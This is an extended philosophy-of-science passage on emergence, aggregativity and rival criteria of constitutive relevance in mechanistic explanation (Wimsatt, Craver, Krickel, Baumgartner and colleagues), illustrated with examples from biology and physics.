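Wimsatt concludes that an organism's fitness is not an aggregate of its fitnesses in the separate environments, even though neither formula includes the order of the environments. Sorting the patches is enough to turn a fine mixture into large blocks, so if order made no difference, the organism's fitness would have to be both 0.5 and 0.3. He also concludes that both formulas depend on approximations made in deriving them.

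Wimsatt explains where each approximation holds by imagining a water buffalo and a fruit fly crossing a checkerboard, with air at 50°C above the black squares and 0°C above the white ones. If the squares are 10 metres wide, the buffalo's large body averages out the differences, so it copes as if the air were a comfortable 25°C. The fly would be in serious danger before it reached the end of a square.

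Wimsatt also uses this to explain why people claim that organisms are "nothing but" bags of genes, or that the mind is nothing but neural activity. Early in an investigation, researchers may have a good list of parts but know little about how they interact. They treat the interactions as all alike, so the system looks more aggregative than it is. He thinks this happened in the early claims for the Human Genome Project. The project later had to add comparisons between species and studies of development.

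A property sometimes looks aggregative, and may come close to passing all four tests, because an intricate mechanism is organised to make it so. Meiosis, the cell division that produces gametes, normally puts exactly one chromosome from each pair into each gamete. This makes gametes look more like simple collections of chromosomes, but it takes elaborate machinery. Similarly, a calculator can add numbers correctly without being a mere aggregate of its parts.

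### Emergence without mystery

Wimsatt (1997) argued in *Aggregativity* that most scientists call a property of a system emergent if it depends on how the parts are organised. Philosophers have often reserved the word for properties that nobody could explain in terms of the parts. Wimsatt analysed emergence in the scientists' sense as a failure of aggregativity, so a property is emergent if it fails even one of the four tests.

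Emergence of this kind is compatible with reduction, by which Wimsatt means explaining what a system does by the properties and interactions of its parts. One of his examples is an electronic oscillator, built by connecting a coil, a capacitor and a resistor in a closed circuit with a voltage source. None of these parts oscillates by itself, and they do not oscillate together until they are connected. The oscillation is therefore emergent, but engineers can still calculate its frequency from the properties of the parts. If the resistance is small, the frequency is close to 1/(2π√(LC)), where L is the inductance of the coil and C is the capacitance.

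Wimsatt predicts that as scientists replace simple models with more realistic ones, they will discover more ways in which properties depend on organisation. This contradicts the older view that emergence was a sign of ignorance and would disappear as science progressed.

Povich and Craver accept this analysis and call it organisational emergence. They also use aggregates to explain what a mechanism is, describing them as "the lower limit of mechanistic organization", where no interaction between components is relevant to the property of the whole. This fits Wimsatt's description of aggregativity as a limiting case in which organisation is absent. But he mainly uses the conditions to learn about a system's organisation, by finding which condition a property fails, under which decomposition and by how much.

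Talk of a lower limit is also misleading because a system's place on a scale from heaps to organisms depends on which property is being considered. The heap of stones is at the bottom for its mass but well above the bottom for its stability. Povich and Craver can easily avoid this problem, since they already define mechanisms and levels relative to a phenomenon.

### Does almost everything fail?

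Mass is the only property in Wimsatt's table that he considers truly aggregative. Elsewhere he adds energy, momentum and net electric charge, all of which are conserved. Even mass is not strictly aggregative. Kistler points out in *The Material Mind* that a solid has slightly less mass than its atoms would have separately, because binding them together lowers their energy. The difference is tiny (about one part in ten billion for iron), but the interaction between the atoms does affect the total.

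In *Emergence Made Ontological*, Huneman objects to any account that defines emergence by comparing wholes with their parts, because many ordinary properties would then be emergent and the label may not be very useful. He proposes instead that a process is emergent when nobody can find a shortcut that avoids simulating it step by step.

Wimsatt concedes that critics might fairly call his notion of emergence very weak, but replies that it matches how the scientists he knows use the word. This reply may not satisfy someone who wants emergence to be special, but the weakness matters less to someone who wants to know what to add to a parts list. We would expect most properties to depend on organisation, and the four tests give more information than the single label "emergent". For example, they distinguish the volume of salt water, which depends on how the salt and the water interact, from the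 stability of a rock pile, which also depends on where each stone goes.

Kistler objects instead that the first three conditions miss some clear cases of emergence. A quartz crystal is transparent and has a regular shape, although its molecules have neither property. It keeps both properties if we exchange some of its molecules or remove a few. Kistler concludes that the fourth condition, about interaction, is the only one that every emergent property must violate.

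This does not refute Wimsatt, who requires only one failed test. It is also less clear than Kistler suggests that the crystal passes the first test. Exchanging identical molecules leaves their arrangement unchanged. If we rearranged the atoms at random, we would get something more like glass, which is still transparent but does not grow into crystals with flat faces. So the crystal's shape depends on how its atoms are arranged.

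Kistler also argues that interaction is not enough for emergence, because the stones in a heap attract one another by gravity and the heap's mass is still aggregative. But Wimsatt's fourth condition excludes only interactions that affect the property in question, and the attraction between the stones has practically no effect on their total mass.

### The pressure of a gas

The pressure of a gas is a textbook example of explaining a whole by its parts, and it comes close to being aggregative. This makes it an awkward case for the idea that explaining something constitutively means showing how it depends on organisation.

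A molecule of mass *m* bounces back and forth between two walls of a box that are a distance L apart. If its speed along that line is v, each collision reverses its motion and transfers momentum 2*m*v to the wall. It returns to the same wall every 2L/v seconds, so the average force on that wall is *m*v²/L. The pressure is the sum of these forces for all N molecules divided by the area of the wall. If the molecules move equally in all directions, this equals N*m*⟨u²⟩/3V, where V is the volume of the box and ⟨u²⟩ is the molecules' average squared speed in three dimensions.

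We can apply the four tests by treating the molecules as the parts and holding the box fixed. If two molecules exchange places, the average pressure does not change. If we double the number of molecules at the same temperature, the pressure doubles. If we divide the molecules into two groups, the pressures from each group add up to the total. In a thin gas, the molecules interact too little to affect the pressure noticeably. The pressure therefore passes all four tests, or very nearly, but the explanation is still a good one.

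No real gas passes the tests perfectly, since molecules attract one another and take up space, which matters when the gas is dense. But the small ways in which the pressure fails the tests can't be why the explanation succeeds, because it works best for thin gases, where the pressure is closest to being aggregative.

Wimsatt's better answer is that a system which is aggregative under some decomposition is "almost trivially mechanistically explicable", because the parts all contribute to the property in the same simple way. Povich and Craver can answer similarly. They treat aggregates and mechanisms as two species of one genus, since both relate the properties of a whole to those of its parts, and note that many mechanisms, including steam engines, rely on both kinds of relation.

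These answers preserve the contrast between aggregates and mechanisms, but they also imply that, if the explanation of gas pressure is constitutive, a constitutive explanation does not always need much organisation among the parts it cites. Beyond listing the molecules, the explanation of gas pressure mostly cites their activities, namely moving and striking the walls.

There is some organisation in the example too, although most of it is in the relation between the molecules and the box. Without walls, the molecules would fly apart. If they all moved from left to right and back again, they would push on only two of the walls. The calculation assumes a closed box and random directions, just as the original amplifier example assumed a series connection. If we count the walls as parts, the pressure no longer passes the first test, since we cannot expect it to stay the same when we swap pieces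 of wall for gas molecules. This seems the best reply to the objection, although it does not make the arrangement of the molecules among themselves any more important.

### Failing the tests without a mechanism

A property can also fail the tests when there is no mechanism for it. The jigsaw puzzle has no mechanism for showing its picture, yet the picture fails the first test. A telephone number stops reaching the right person if we rearrange its digits, even though the digits don't interact.

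This is an objection only to someone who treats every non-aggregate as a mechanism, since Wimsatt did not mean his conditions to define one. A property that fails a test depends on something beyond a simple combination of the parts, but we still have to find out whether the parts are doing anything and, if so, how their activities produce the result.

The tests also do not identify which parts belong in the explanation. Suppose each of our three ideal amplifiers has a small lamp on the front, wired so that it has no effect on the signal. If we remove the amplifier with a gain of 5, the total gain falls from 30 to 6. If we remove only a lamp, the total gain stays at 30. The second condition allows a property to stay the same or change in amount, so the total gain passes the test in both cases. To exclude the lamp from the explanation and keep the amplifier, we need a criterion of constitutive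 relevance.

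## Constitutive relevance as mutual manipulability, and the charge of incoherence

We can rule out the lamp on the amplifier because we know how it connects to everything else. Neuroscientists seldom start with that knowledge. Suppose a volunteer in a brain scanner is completing word stems (the first few letters of a word). Certain neurons fire, and blood flow increases in the regions where they fire. The volunteer's pupils narrow whenever a new stem lights up the screen, and the heart beats throughout.

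Only some of this belongs to the mechanism for completing words. The heartbeat is a background condition, since the volunteer could not do any task without it. The narrowing of the pupils is a mere correlate, since the bright screen sets off both it and the task. Craver and Bechtel (2007), in *Top-down causation without top-down causes*, describe how researchers use the extra blood flow to work out which brain regions contribute to a task. But if the volunteer would have found the word just as well without the extra blood, the increase is, like the glow of the lamp, a sterile effect, which the mechanism causes but which contributes nothing to the phenomenon.

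### Three experiments and one criterion

Craver proposed a criterion of constitutive relevance in his 2007 book *Explaining the Brain*, based on how neuroscientists test whether something is a component. They use three main kinds of experiment, called interlevel experiments because the researcher changes something at one mechanistic level and looks for a difference at another.

Researchers can inhibit a part and observe the whole. When they damage a rat's hippocampus, for example, the rat gets worse at finding its way around a maze. They can also stimulate a part and observe the whole, as Kumar and colleagues did with red light and the worm's touch neurons. Both of these are bottom-up experiments. In a top-down experiment, researchers get the whole to do something and record what a part does meanwhile. As a rat explores, for instance, some cells in its hippocampus fire rapidly whenever it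 enters a particular place. (Researchers could also stop the whole from behaving in some way and see what changes in its parts, but Craver sets this aside because neuroscientists rarely do it.)

Any one of these experiments can mislead. Recording during a task detects changes in blood flow and the pupils as well as in neurons. Inhibiting parts can make the heart seem relevant, because stopping the heart also stops the task. And stimulating a cell strongly enough may produce the behaviour through a process that doesn't normally produce it.

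Craver therefore combined them. Let S be a whole and ψ its behaviour, such as a worm and its reversing, and let X be an entity and φ its activity, such as AVM and its firing. X's φ-ing is constitutively relevant to S's ψ-ing if three conditions hold:

1. Parthood: X is part of S.
2. Bottom-up change: under the conditions that the explanation is about, some change to X's φ-ing changes S's ψ-ing.
3. Top-down change: under those same conditions, some change to S's ψ-ing changes X's φ-ing.

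Craver spelled out the two kinds of change using Woodward's ideal interventions. If an ideal intervention sets φ to φ₁, then ψ takes a value f(φ₁). If an ideal intervention sets ψ to ψ₁, then φ takes a value g(ψ₁). Philosophers call the criterion mutual manipulability because intervening on either variable changes the other.

The criterion seems to classify the scanner example correctly. Completing words changes blood flow, but the extra flow fails the bottom-up condition if preventing it makes no difference to the task. The criterion needs the phrase "under the conditions that the explanation is about" because cutting off the brain's blood supply altogether would certainly make a difference. The heartbeat during word-stem completion is Craver's example of a background condition, and Krickel discusses it in *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance*. Stopping the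 heart stops the task, but getting someone to complete words does not change how the heart beats.

That last claim is not always true. A volunteer who finds the task stressful may have a faster pulse, and the heart would then meet all three conditions. Craver's later criterion, matched interlevel experiments, would help because it requires the changes in the different experiments to be similar in kind and size, and a slightly faster pulse is very different from a stopped heart.

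### The charge of incoherence

Several critics have argued that no ideal intervention on a whole with respect to one of its own parts is possible. Baumgartner and Gebharter give one of the most detailed versions of this argument in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*. Their example is the Mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when touched. Cells in the plant release potassium, the pressure inside them drops, and the surrounding tissue collapses.

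The argument has three main premises:

1. The behaviour of a whole cannot change unless the behaviour of at least one of its components changes. (Philosophers say that the behaviour of the whole *supervenes* on that of its components.)
2. A whole and its components do not cause one another.
3. An ideal intervention on a whole with respect to a part affects the part, if at all, only by way of the whole.

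Suppose that the release of potassium is a component of the mechanism for folding. By the top-down condition, some ideal intervention on the folding must change the release of potassium. Call this intervention I. It causes a change in the folding and a change in the potassium, so the causal arrows must run in one of three ways:

- I → folding → potassium
- I → potassium → folding
- folding ← I → potassium

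Both chains include causation between a whole and its own component, which premise 2 rules out. If the intervention instead acts on the folding and the potassium separately, it reaches the potassium by a path that bypasses the folding, so by premise 3 it is not ideal. So no ideal intervention on the folding changes the potassium.

An intervention that changes the folding through some other component and leaves the potassium alone does not satisfy the top-down condition, which requires the potassium to change. Premise 1 allows such an intervention, and it may even be ideal with respect to the potassium.

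The argument does not depend on the Mimosa example. If it works, no component of any mechanism can meet the top-down condition. Baumgartner and Gebharter conclude that mutual manipulability, combined with Woodward's theory, implies that nothing is constitutively relevant to anything.

The argument also works without supervenience, since Craver and colleagues show that it is enough for the whole to overlap its parts. AVM's firing is part of the worm's reversal, so a researcher cannot first change the reversal and have that cause a change in the firing. Craver and colleagues accept that ideal interventions on wholes with respect to their parts are impossible, and avoid the contradiction by denying that interlevel experiments need them.

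### Accepting that wholes and parts cause each other

Bert Leuridan drew a different conclusion in 2012. As Baumgartner and Gebharter report, he showed that any intervention that fits Craver's definition also fits Woodward's. So if we can change the whole by intervening on the part, and the part by intervening on the whole, Woodward's theory implies that each causes the other. Leuridan accepted this and treated constitutive relevance as a special, two-way form of causation.

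This avoids the contradiction by giving up premise 2. The top-down intervention can then take the route I → folding → potassium. But every component then forms a causal loop with its whole, and influence passes round the loop instantly. Baumgartner and Gebharter point out that ordinary causal structures are nothing like this.

Most New Mechanists reject causation between levels, and Craver and Bechtel collect their reasons. Causes have to be distinct from their effects. To use David Lewis's example, saying a whole sentence does not cause someone to say the first half of it. Some philosophers also think that causes transmit something, such as energy, to their effects. But a part cannot transmit its energy to the whole, because that energy already belongs to the whole.

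Timing is also a problem, because if the part and the whole each acquire a property only because the other acquires one at the same moment, neither can acquire its property first. We could avoid this circle by supposing that influence takes time to pass between levels. But causation normally runs one way. A virus causes spots, but the spots do not cause the virus, whereas the dependence between a mechanism and its components runs both ways.

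Craver and Bechtel admit that none of these arguments is decisive, since someone could always broaden the meaning of "cause". Their main point is that this is unnecessary, because they can analyse apparent causation between levels as a *mechanistically mediated effect*, which combines ordinary causation within a level with the constitutive relation between a mechanism and its parts.

Suppose Hal starts a game of tennis and his muscle cells begin to use more glucose. Playing tennis partly consists of nerve signals reaching muscles. Those signals cause the muscle cells to use up ATP, a molecule that stores energy, and this in turn allows the cells to break down more glucose. All the causation is between components, although it sounds as if the whole person is acting on his own cells. The only step between levels, from playing tennis to the nerve signals, is constitutive.

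This analysis explains why people find it natural to say that the match changed Hal's cells, but it does not fix the problem with the 2007 criterion, which still requires an ideal intervention on the whole. It also cannot replace the criterion. Craver and Bechtel describe a man pushing a cart full of hot dogs to a street corner. The hot dogs move because the cart does, but they do not help move it, whereas Hal's muscle cells help him play. We still need an account of constitutive relevance to explain this difference.

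### Fat-handed interventions

An intervention is *fat-handed* if it affects its target by more than one route. In Krickel's example, someone hits a moving car with a huge hammer, which stops the car and smashes the windscreen. We can't conclude that the smashed windscreen stopped the car, since the hammer could have done both separately.

In most experiments, a more precise tool could correct fat-handedness. One could smash only the windscreen, for example, and see whether the car keeps going. But no tool could change a whole without changing any of its components. Craver and colleagues therefore think the label is misleading here. A fat-handed intervention normally causes trouble because it changes two things that could each have produced the effect independently, and a whole is not a cause independent of its own part.

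Other philosophers have tried to use this unavoidable fat-handedness. Krickel reports that Felipe Romero gave up on ideal interventions in mechanisms. He proposed defining a component as a part of the whole where every intervention on the part also changes the whole, and every intervention on the whole also changes at least one component.

Krickel objects that this is too strict, because scientists can sometimes change a component without changing the phenomenon. For instance, if two proteins can do the same job in a cell, swapping one for the other may not change what the cell does.

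Baumgartner and Gebharter require only that every intervention on the whole is fat-handed, but first they have to change Woodward's theory. In 2011, Woodward relaxed his definition of an intervention so that an intervention on a variable may also directly change whatever that variable supervenes on. This makes top-down interventions possible, but it also makes the folding of the Mimosa count as a cause of the potassium release. Baumgartner and Gebharter therefore add that X causes Y only if it is possible to change X and have Y change strictly later. The folding and its components overlap in time, so on this definition they do not cause each other.

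The revised theory is consistent, but it creates a problem about evidence. If a touch directly affects both the folding and the potassium, they will change together whether or not one is a component of the other. Mutual manipulability therefore cannot show that the potassium is constitutively relevant.

Baumgartner and Gebharter propose that we keep looking for other causes of the folding. If the folding and the potassium were only two effects of the touch, we would expect to find something eventually that changes the folding without changing the potassium or any other proposed component. If every cause we find also changes at least one of these components, the best explanation is that the components constitute the folding.

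Krickel doubts that scientists reason in this way, and points out that the search never ends, since the next intervention could always be the exception. She also argues that the criterion does not exclude the windscreen. If we add it to a list of the car's components, every intervention on the car's motion will still change something on the list.

Baumgartner and Gebharter have a partial reply, because they also require each item on the list to satisfy mutual manipulability. If someone breaks only the windscreen and the car drives on, the windscreen fails the bottom-up condition. But then the bottom-up experiment excludes the windscreen, and the search for fat-handed interventions adds nothing in this case.

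### Sufficient, or also necessary?

Baumgartner and Gebharter read the 2007 criterion as a complete definition, so that a part is constitutively relevant if and only if it meets all three conditions. Craver and colleagues insist that he offered it only as a sufficient condition, so a part that fails it may still be relevant.

The confusion comes from a second condition that Craver gave, for showing that a part is *irrelevant*. Let B stand for "changing the part changes the whole" and T for "changing the whole changes the part". Craver's condition for relevance is that B and T are both true. Baumgartner and Gebharter take him to say that a part is irrelevant if B and T are *not both true*. Together, those two claims would give a definition. But what Craver wrote was that a part is irrelevant if B and T are *both false*, which leaves some cases open:

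| B: part changes whole | T: whole changes part | Craver | Baumgartner and Gebharter's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | relevant | relevant |
| true | false | undecided | irrelevant |
| false | true | undecided | irrelevant |
| false | false | irrelevant | irrelevant |

The text supports Craver. The passage, which Baumgartner and Gebharter quote themselves, requires both that one cannot manipulate the whole through the part and that one cannot manipulate the part through the whole.

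The charge of incoherence is weaker if the criterion is only sufficient for relevance. A part could then be relevant without passing the test, so it no longer follows that mechanisms have no components. But the charge is still serious, because if no ideal intervention on a whole can change its parts, no part ever passes, and we cannot use the criterion to show that anything is relevant.

The weaker reading also has a drawback. The heartbeat falls in the second row of the table, since stopping the heart stops the task but performing the task does not change the heart. Craver wanted the heartbeat to count as irrelevant, and it does on Baumgartner and Gebharter's reading, but on his own reading the criterion leaves the question open.

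But that row also includes the unchanging walls around a car engine's pistons, which Povich and Craver count as components, so it would be a mistake to exclude everything in it. Similarly, the third row includes both sterile effects, such as the extra blood flow, and working parts whose backups take over when we remove them. Neither reading therefore gives the right answer in every case.

### Krickel's repair

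Krickel thinks the critics were too quick to represent a whole phenomenon with one variable. An action potential, the electrical signal that travels along a neuron, rises, peaks and falls, and then the neuron becomes temporarily harder to excite. Different components matter at different stages. If we represent all of this with a single variable, we may learn that a component is relevant but not which stage it is relevant to.

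Dividing the phenomenon into stages also suggests a way to avoid the incoherence. A component cannot cause the whole phenomenon that it belongs to, or be an effect of it. But it can be an effect of an *earlier stage* of the phenomenon and a cause of a *later* one, because it does not overlap with either. On Krickel's account, X's φ-ing is constitutively relevant to S's ψ-ing if and only if:

1. X's φ-ing is a spatial part of S's ψ-ing, which means that X is inside S and is φ-ing while S is ψ-ing.
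2. Some stage of S's ψ-ing causes X's φ-ing.
3. X's φ-ing causes some stage of S's ψ-ing.

Her example is a mouse in the Morris water maze, a pool of cloudy water with a platform hidden below the surface. Researchers put the mouse in the water, and it swims until it finds the platform. If they had put it in at a different place, its hippocampus would have been active differently a little later. If they had interfered with its hippocampus at that point, the mouse might have taken longer to find the platform. The hippocampus's activity is therefore constitutively relevant to the mouse's navigation.

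The activity of the mouse's stomach is normally not relevant, because neither kind of change would make a difference. But if a mouse's stomach growls whenever the mouse moves quickly, and the growling then affects how the mouse moves, Krickel counts the growling as relevant.

Unlike Leuridan, Krickel does not treat constitutive relevance itself as causation. The hippocampus affects a stage of the navigation, and a stage of the navigation affects the hippocampus, but the hippocampus and the navigation as a whole do not cause each other. She also keeps Craver's distinction between bottom-up and top-down experiments, which she thinks the fat-handedness accounts lose because they treat every intervention as acting on both levels at once.

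Her account removes the contradiction but gives up the idea of intervening on the whole phenomenon. It also still implies causation from higher to lower levels, as Krickel acknowledges. Putting the mouse in the water at a different place changes what the whole mouse does at that moment and what its neurons do. If the change in those neurons is enough to explain what the hippocampus does next, it is not clear what the behaviour of the whole mouse adds. Krickel accepts that this worry needs an answer but does not try to give one in the paper.

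It is also unclear how well Krickel's account handles background conditions, a problem she raises for the fat-handedness accounts. Swimming makes a mouse's heart beat faster, and the faster heartbeat sends more blood to the muscles that carry the mouse to the platform, so the heart meets all three of her conditions. This may be the right result if the phenomenon is swimming to the platform, but not if it is remembering where the platform is. To exclude the heart, we would have to describe the phenomenon more narrowly, and her conditions do not specify how to do that.

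A related difficulty is that a component active during the first stage of a phenomenon has no earlier stage to cause its activity, and one active during the last stage has no later stage to affect. Krickel responds by dividing these stages more finely, so that part of the first stage comes before the first component's activity and part of the last stage comes after the last component's activity.

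This works only if the phenomenon begins before its first component becomes active and ends after its last one stops. If the worm's reflex begins with the touch, the touch is an earlier stage that causes AVM to fire. If it begins with the firing of AVM, there is no earlier stage, however finely we divide the reflex, and AVM fails the test. Whether AVM counts as a component therefore depends on where we say the reflex begins.

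## Constitutive relevance as causal betweenness, coupling or regularity

On Krickel's account, whether AVM is a component depends on where we say the worm's reflex begins. Craver and colleagues (2021) fix the starting point by defining a phenomenon by its input and output, and they count as components whatever lies causally between the two. If the input is a touch on the head and the output is backward movement, AVM is a component because the touch makes it fire and its firing helps make the worm reverse.

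The idea of causal betweenness was developed from work by Prychitko and by Harinen, who argued in *Mutual manipulability and causal inbetweenness* (2014) that testing for relevance involves three variables, not two. Researchers set up the conditions under which a whole normally does something, then observe both the part and the outcome. One of Harinen's examples is a bicycle's brakes, where the input is squeezing the lever and the output is slowing down. The cable is between the two because squeezing the lever moves it, and the brakes don't work if it can't move. The speedometer is not between them, because its reading falls when the rider brakes but switching it off doesn't affect the braking. Nor is a mudguard, because loosening it can jam the brakes but squeezing the lever doesn't loosen it.

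This avoids the charge of incoherence, because nobody has to intervene on a whole with respect to its own part. The squeeze, the movement of the cable and the slowing down are distinct events in an ordinary causal chain. Harinen concludes that the experiments detect a causal relation, although he still thinks the relation between a whole and all its components together is not causal.

### Matched interlevel experiments

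Causal betweenness is what Craver and colleagues think constitutive relevance *is*. They also offer a way of finding out whether a part has it, which they call matched interlevel experiments. They consider a part's activity relevant if four conditions hold:

1. Inhibition: when experimenters start the input but prevent or inhibit the part's activity, the output changes or does not occur.
2. Stimulation: when they stimulate the part's activity, the output occurs.
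3. Recording: when they start the input and the output follows, they also detect the part's activity.
4. Matching: the activity they inhibit or stimulate is of the same kind as the activity they record, and falls within an overlapping range.

Experimenters could silence ALML (the left neuron of the ALM pair) and touch the worm's head, stimulate ALML with an electric current, and record from it during a normal touch.

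Craver and colleagues explain the matching condition with ALML, a neuron in the worm that can die from too much stimulation. Brushing the worm's head with a hair makes ALML fire faster, but never fast enough to kill it. Making ALML fire much faster than that can kill it. If we ignored the rates, we might combine these results and wrongly conclude that ALML's firing lies causally between the brushing and the neuron's death.

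The inhibition condition would arguably exclude this case anyway, because silencing a brushed neuron does not change whether it survives. Matching matters more in another of the paper's examples. Suppose a touch makes a neuron fire in bursts, and experimenters then drive the same neuron at a steady 80 spikes per second and see the worm turn. The neuron could count as "activated" both times, but steady firing might make the worm turn by a route that a touch never uses.

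Craver and colleagues admit that the matching condition is vague, since they have no general account of how much overlap is enough or what makes two activities instances of the same kind.

They offer the four conditions as sufficient but not necessary evidence of relevance. Scientists can also use other evidence, such as timing or the fact that two neurons have no synapse between them.

Betweenness itself is harder to define. Hans Reichenbach proposed in 1956 that, roughly, B is causally between A and C if C is more probable given B than given A, and if A makes no further difference to the probability of C once we know B has happened. In symbols, P(C|B) > P(C|A) and P(C|A and B) = P(C|B). Salmon objected that a cause can bring about its effect by an unlikely route. If a footballer's shot bounces off the referee's head into the goal, the bounce lies between the shot and the goal even though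 it probably made a goal less likely. Craver and colleagues agree with Salmon that there must also be a continuous process in which each event helps to produce the next. They don't say what production is, and the same problem arose for productive activities.

### Is anything constitutive left?

Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, argue that this proposal abandons what made the 2007 criterion interesting. Craver had presented constitutive relevance as a relation different from causation, in which a whole and its parts depend on each other. On the new account, the part depends on the input and the output depends on the part, but nothing depends on the phenomenon. Tapping a worm's head changes the input. Changing the phenomenon, which is the relation between input and output, would require something like rewiring the worm's nervous system,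 and none of the matched experiments does that. Baumgartner and Casini conclude that the new account turns constitutive explanation into a kind of causal explanation.

Şerban (2026), in *Rethinking interlevel experiments*, reaches a similar conclusion from experiments on the action potential. She argues that experiments that meet the four conditions establish only causal mediation, in which one thing affects another through a third. She does not think this undermines mechanistic explanation, because its power comes from skilful investigation of complicated causal structures at several scales. Someone who wants to know which neurons to leave out of a list of parts can accept that the experiments establish only causal mediation, provided that mediation picks out the right neurons.

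Kistler (2025), in *Constitution and Causation in Mechanisms*, thinks the loss is more serious. Suppose the worm's reflex is nothing but a chain of firing neurons between a touch and a movement. Each neuron's firing also has an input and an output, so by the same reasoning it is nothing but a chain of channels opening and ions moving. Eventually we are left with one long chain of fundamental physical activities, and the neurons and the reflex become convenient labels for stretches of it. Kistler calls this mechanistic nihilism. He objects that scientists stimulate and observe whole worms and whole neurons, which is a good reason to think that these are real. He adds that there may be no fundamental level, and that causation may have no place in fundamental physics.

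This differs slightly from what Craver and colleagues say. They write that the higher-level activity "just is" an organised collection of lower-level ones, but they still distinguish the level of inputs and outputs from the level of components. Similarly, a clock still runs even if its running just is the organised turning of its wheels. Kistler's stronger point is that their diagram has no variable for the whole activity, so it cannot represent how that activity relates to its components.

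In *The Confirmation of Non-Causal Dependencies*, Aizawa replies to Kistler by asking what the four conditions are for. Scientific practice, including scientists' belief in whole worms, matters if the conditions describe how scientists actually work, but not if they only set out one coherent way to establish relevance.

Aizawa doubts that matched experiments are the usual practice. In 1952, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley clamped the voltage of an axon and measured the current across its membrane. The early current flowed inwards when the surrounding fluid contained sodium, outwards when the sodium was removed, and inwards again when it was restored. Hodgkin and Huxley could not measure the movement of sodium ions directly. They inferred, as the best explanation of the currents, that the membrane had become permeable to sodium, which moved in or out depending on where it was more concentrated.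 This is compatible with the 2021 account, which allows other kinds of evidence, but it suggests that matched experiments are less prominent in science than in this debate.

### Ruling parts out

Baumgartner and Casini also object that matched experiments can show that a part is relevant but never that it is irrelevant. Craver had used his original criterion to exclude the extra blood flow in the brain during a task. Blood flow also fails the inhibition condition of the new test, but this doesn't show that it is irrelevant, because a real component can fail the test too.

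This matters in the debate over extended cognition, the view that a person's thinking can include things outside the body. Paul Smart, for example, has used the matched experiments to argue that a wearable holographic device and the holograms it produces are components of the process by which its user predicts the structure of proteins. Baumgartner and Casini reply that the test is biased in favour of such claims because it can never count against one.

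The complaint applies to the test more than to the definition. If relevance is causal betweenness, the blood flow is irrelevant as long as it does not help to produce the output. To show this, experimenters need to prevent the increase in blood flow and check that nothing else has compensated for its absence. But the definition can exclude things this way only if the meaning of "between" is clear, and Baumgartner and Casini find three possible meanings.

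### Path, process or modulating condition

On the simplest reading, a component is on a causal path from the input to the output. Baumgartner and Casini point out that the list of experiments is then longer than necessary. Recording shows that the input affects the part, and either inhibition or stimulation shows that the part affects the output. Matching would have no purpose, because a path can exist without the same values at both steps.

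On another reading, a change at the start of a causal path must be able to make a difference at the end. In a textbook example, a drug lowers a man's testosterone, and his hair grows if his testosterone falls below a certain threshold. There is a causal path from the drug to his hair, but if no dose can push his testosterone below the threshold, the drug never makes his hair grow.

This reading fits what Craver and colleagues say about continuous processes, and it explains why they want the activities to match. But Baumgartner and Casini construct a system that meets all four conditions even though no influence ever passes through the part being tested. It has four variables that are either on or off, namely the input, the output, a candidate component and a bypass. The bypass is on exactly when the input is. How the others behave depends on a background condition with three settings:

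| Background | The candidate is on | The output is on | Successful experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | always | when the bypass and the candidate are both on | Inhibition: with the input on, switching off the candidate switches off the output |
| 2 | never, unless someone stimulates it | when the candidate is on | Stimulation: switching on the candidate switches on the output |
| 3 | when the input is on | when the bypass is on | Recording: switching on the input switches on the candidate and the output |

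In background 1, the output requires the candidate, but the candidate is on regardless of the input. In background 2, the output follows the candidate, but the input has no effect on the candidate. In background 3, the input switches on the candidate, but the output depends only on the bypass. The candidate therefore never carries influence from the input to the output. The candidate still passes if researchers happen to do each experiment in the background where that experiment succeeds. The activities match because "on" is the same state each time.

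A standard test from research on causation gives the right answer. If we hold the bypass fixed and change the input, the output stays the same in all three backgrounds, so the input doesn't affect the output through the candidate. If we keep the candidate off instead, the input can still affect the output in background 3.

Craver and colleagues could block this counterexample by requiring researchers to do all the experiments in the same background. Inhibition fails in backgrounds 2 and 3, where switching off the candidate makes no difference to the output. Stimulation fails in background 1, where switching on the candidate does nothing unless the input is on as well. The 2007 criterion referred to "the conditions relevant to the request for explanation", but the 2021 list does not. The phrase would be worth restoring, since real backgrounds vary. When Kumar and colleagues stimulated the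 worm's touch neurons, for example, the effect depended on whether the worm was already turning.

The third reading comes from an example that Craver and colleagues give. A bicycle's bottom bracket holds the spindle that connects the two pedal cranks. They count it as a component of the mechanism that turns pedalling into forward motion, because without it pedalling would not move the bicycle. But pedalling does not change the bracket, which is a standing condition, like the oxygen that must be present for a match to set a forest on fire. So perhaps a component can affect *how* the input leads to the output without being affected by the input.

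Baumgartner and Casini object that such a standing condition is not causally between the two. If we count it anyway, we seem to have to count gravity, mild weather and friction with the road as well. We could exclude these by accepting only standing conditions that are parts of the bicycle, but Craver and colleagues had dropped the parthood requirement and saw that as an advantage.

Craver and colleagues may be able to restore parthood without much difficulty. The charge of incoherence concerned interventions on a whole with respect to its parts, and we can use the bicycle to say where to look for standing conditions without intervening on it in that way. Phenomena such as the erosion of a riverbank pose a greater difficulty, because they think there is no definite whole for the standing conditions to be parts of.

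### No De-Coupling

Baumgartner and Casini prefer a theory they first published in 2017. It develops the idea from Baumgartner and Gebharter that no cause can change a phenomenon without changing any of its components. On the No De-Coupling theory, an activity is constitutively relevant to a phenomenon if and only if it belongs to a set of activities that meets four conditions:

1. Parthood: the activities in the set are parts of the phenomenon in space and time.
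2. Coupling: every cause of the phenomenon that we are considering also changes at least one activity in the set.
3. Minimality: we cannot remove any activity from the set without breaking the coupling.
4. No De-Coupling: the coupling remains however many further causes of the phenomenon we consider.

Suppose a soprano and an alto are singing a duet, and the phenomenon is the total amount of sound they produce. If the alto has a sore throat, her voice is weaker and the total falls. A conductor's gesture may make both sing louder. Anything that changes the total has to change at least one voice, so the two voices are coupled to it. We can't leave the alto out of the set, because her sore throat would then change the total without changing anything in the set. The singers also turn pages, but we can leave that out without breaking the coupling, so Minimality excludes it.

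Baumgartner and Casini infer constitution as the best explanation of why nobody ever finds a cause that affects the total but neither voice. Baumgartner and Gebharter made the same kind of inference about the Mimosa.

Serban and Holm (2018), in *Constitutive relevance in interlevel experiments*, argue that this theory describes research on memory and long-term potentiation better than mutual manipulability does. Unlike the matched experiments, it also gives a condition for irrelevance, but this advantage is limited in practice because a part that fails in one set may still belong to another. Baumgartner and Casini therefore accept that we can exclude a part only provisionally, after a long search for a suitable set.

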